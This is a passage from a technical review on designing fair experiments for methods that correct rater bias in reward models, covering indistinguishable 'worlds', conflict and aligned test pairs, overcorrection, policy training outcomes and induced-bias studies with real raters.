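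Outside information can matter more than the method that uses it. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) estimates the share of a system's answers that satisfied users, based on ratings that dissatisfied users are more likely to leave. The paper simulates ratings on UltraFeedback, a public dataset, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth. As the bias ratio rose from 1:1 to 30:1, the average rating missed the true share by 25 to 43 percentage points. The paper's method missed by 4 to 13 points when it started with rough knowledge of how users respond, while versions without that knowledge missed by 22 to 33.

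The gap arises because different explanations fit the same ratings. Suppose 1,000 users leave 30 positive and 70 negative ratings. If 600 of the users were satisfied, then 5% of the satisfied and 17.5% of the dissatisfied left a rating. If 800 were satisfied, the rates were 3.75% and 35%. Morandi and Viswanathan say that operators can learn what they need from the feedback channel without knowing the truth, but the counts are identical in these two cases and do not show how readily each group responds.

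In a fair comparison, every method gets the same judge, trusted comparisons and tuning data, or the researchers at least report what each method received. Tuning data count because choosing settings on pairs with known answers uses those answers. The comparison also needs the baseline that Horter and colleagues omitted, which uses the outside information without the raters' feedback. Repeating the test with a less accurate judge would show how much each method relies on the judge.

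### Two worlds with the same labels

Suppose that in one world, as in the design above, detail is worth nothing to raters, but they mistakenly add 1.5 to the value of detailed answers. In a second world, detail really is worth 1.5 to them and they have no bias. Both groups make the same choices, so the experimenter can give each method identical training data for the two worlds. On conflict pairs, however, the clear answer is better in the first world and the detailed one is better in the second.

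A method without outside information learns the same reward model in both worlds, so its accuracy on conflict pairs must average 50% across them. This applies the bandit equivalence of Biechy and colleagues to reward recovery. The table shows three reward models trained on these labels.

| | Standard | Subtracts 1.5 for detail | Subtracts 3 for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weight on detail | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
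| Agreement with new biased labels | 76% | 68% | 43% |
| Clean pairs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Aligned pairs | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Conflict pairs, detail worthless | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Conflict pairs, detail worth 1.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The paired worlds also provide a check on the experiment. If a method that supposedly had no outside information averages well above 50%, information about the true preferences has leaked into it, perhaps through tuning.

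A method can do better only if it has information that differs between the two worlds. Suppose a trusted rater judges some conflict pairs with β = 1 and without bias. The rater would pick the clear answer 73% of the time in the first world and 38% in the second, so about 20 of these comparisons would identify the right world 95% of the time. Trusted comparisons on clean pairs would not help, however many were collected, because the rater would pick the clear answer 73% of the time in both worlds.

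The comparison should reward methods that report their uncertainty. Scoring by log loss would do this because it heavily penalises unjustified confidence, as in the earlier example of the short-sighted walker.

### Scoring each kind of pair separately

The standard model in the table agrees best with the biased labels. In the first world, scoring on those labels would therefore rank it highest, even though it gets every conflict pair wrong. But a score on conflict pairs alone would not distinguish the correct adjustment from one that subtracts twice as much. Only the aligned pairs show that the larger adjustment is excessive, because it makes the model penalize detail.

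Methods that remove a bias can overcorrect. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier work in which two ways of removing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. Those annotators may have been biased too, but the longer response was probably better on some of those prompts.

With real text, experimenters need a way to make conflict pairs. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the better response unchanged, rewrites the worse one to include a feature the reward model wrongly favours, and checks that the unchanged response is still better. That check is important, as RM-Bench's concise responses show. The paper used these pairs for training, but the same procedure could produce a test set.

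He et al. scored their corrected reward models on two 2026 benchmarks, RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench. Their scores can show whether an existing reward model has become more robust, but not whether a method recovered what the raters wanted, because nobody controlled the bias in the original training labels.

### Scoring the policy after training

A more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores correspond better to these results, but they found that performance can drop significantly when the reward model and the policy come from different model families.

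As with sycophancy, the result also depends on the starting policy. Suppose two policies in the small design each give clear answers half the time. The first gives brief clear answers and detailed muddled ones 45% of the time each, and the other two kinds 5% each. The second has these percentages swapped, so its detailed answers are usually clear. The table shows how often each policy gives clear answers after training with strength k = 1, when detail is worthless and raters have a bias of 1.5.

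| Reward model | Detailed answers usually muddled | Detailed answers usually clear |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47% | 89% |
| Subtracts 1.5 for detail | 73% | 73% |
| Subtracts 3 for detail | 89% | 47% |

On the first policy, the overcorrected reward model produces the clearest answers because penalising detail happens to remove muddled ones. On the second, the standard reward model does best because rewarding detail happens to remove them. A study with only one starting policy could therefore rank the correct reward model below a biased one.

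Heavier training can again reverse the result. With the first policy, the standard reward model lowers the share of clear answers from 50% to 47% at k = 1, but raises it to 54% at k = 2 and 86% at k = 4. At k = 4, training with this model strongly favours the rare answers that are both clear and detailed. With the correct reward model, the share of clear answers reaches 98% at k = 4. Experimenters should use at least two starting policies and several training strengths, and measure the true reward in each case.

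### Testing real raters under an induced bias

Unlike real raters, simulated raters have exactly the bias that the experimenter specified, so the last stage induces a bias in real people. Researchers would choose questions with known answers and randomly assign raters to a neutral group or to one that receives a misleading cue, such as a wrong answer from a supposed expert. They would train each method on labels from the group that received the cue and score it against the known answers. Participants should consent to a study that may include misleading information, and learn afterwards what was false.

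Dandekar and colleagues showed that a short video can shift people's choices between driving clips, but they did not test whether any method could undo the shift.

Researchers should randomise individual raters rather than whole sessions, because raters who share working conditions may share a bias. If everyone in the biased group worked on the same afternoon, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the cue from that of the session. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also expect bias from raters' mental state to concentrate on the prompts where that state affects judgement, so averaging over all prompts could hide a strong effect on a few.

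Such a study need not be very large. Each group needs about 385 independent judgements to detect a shift from 50% to 60% in the share of judgements that favour the wrong answer, with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. But judgements by the same rater are not independent. If each rater judges 20 pairs, and judgements by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, each group needs about 1,100 judgements, or 56 raters. Comparing two correction methods would take more judgements, because the difference between the methods is probably smaller than the shift caused by the bias.

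Matters of taste have no reference answers, so the neutral group's choices are the natural substitute. Using them assumes that people choose better without the cue, and it leaves in place any bias that both groups already had. Metz and colleagues also doubt that a true reward always exists for such questions.

### What earlier experiments covered

Earlier experiments each met some of these requirements.

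| Requirement | Lee and colleagues (B-Pref) | Shah and colleagues | Lang and colleagues | Horter and colleagues | Biechy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known true reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias in a consistent direction | One rater of six | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several strengths of bias | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Equal outside information | Yes (none) | No, but reported | No | No | Varied deliberately |
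| Worlds with the same labels | No | No | In theory only | No | Yes |
| Separate aligned and conflict pairs | No | No | No | Conflict pairs only | Not applicable |
| Policy scored on true reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Real raters under an induced bias | No | No | No | No | No |

Aligned pairs would be the most useful addition to Horter's experiment, apart from the missing baseline. Biechy and colleagues built the equivalent worlds but tested only whether an observer could detect the bias, so no study in the table has used such worlds to compare methods of recovering a reward. The 2026 benchmarks described above do not combine these features either. *ABC-Align* comes closest on the first three rows, with a hidden reward and a bias whose strength the experimenter can raise.
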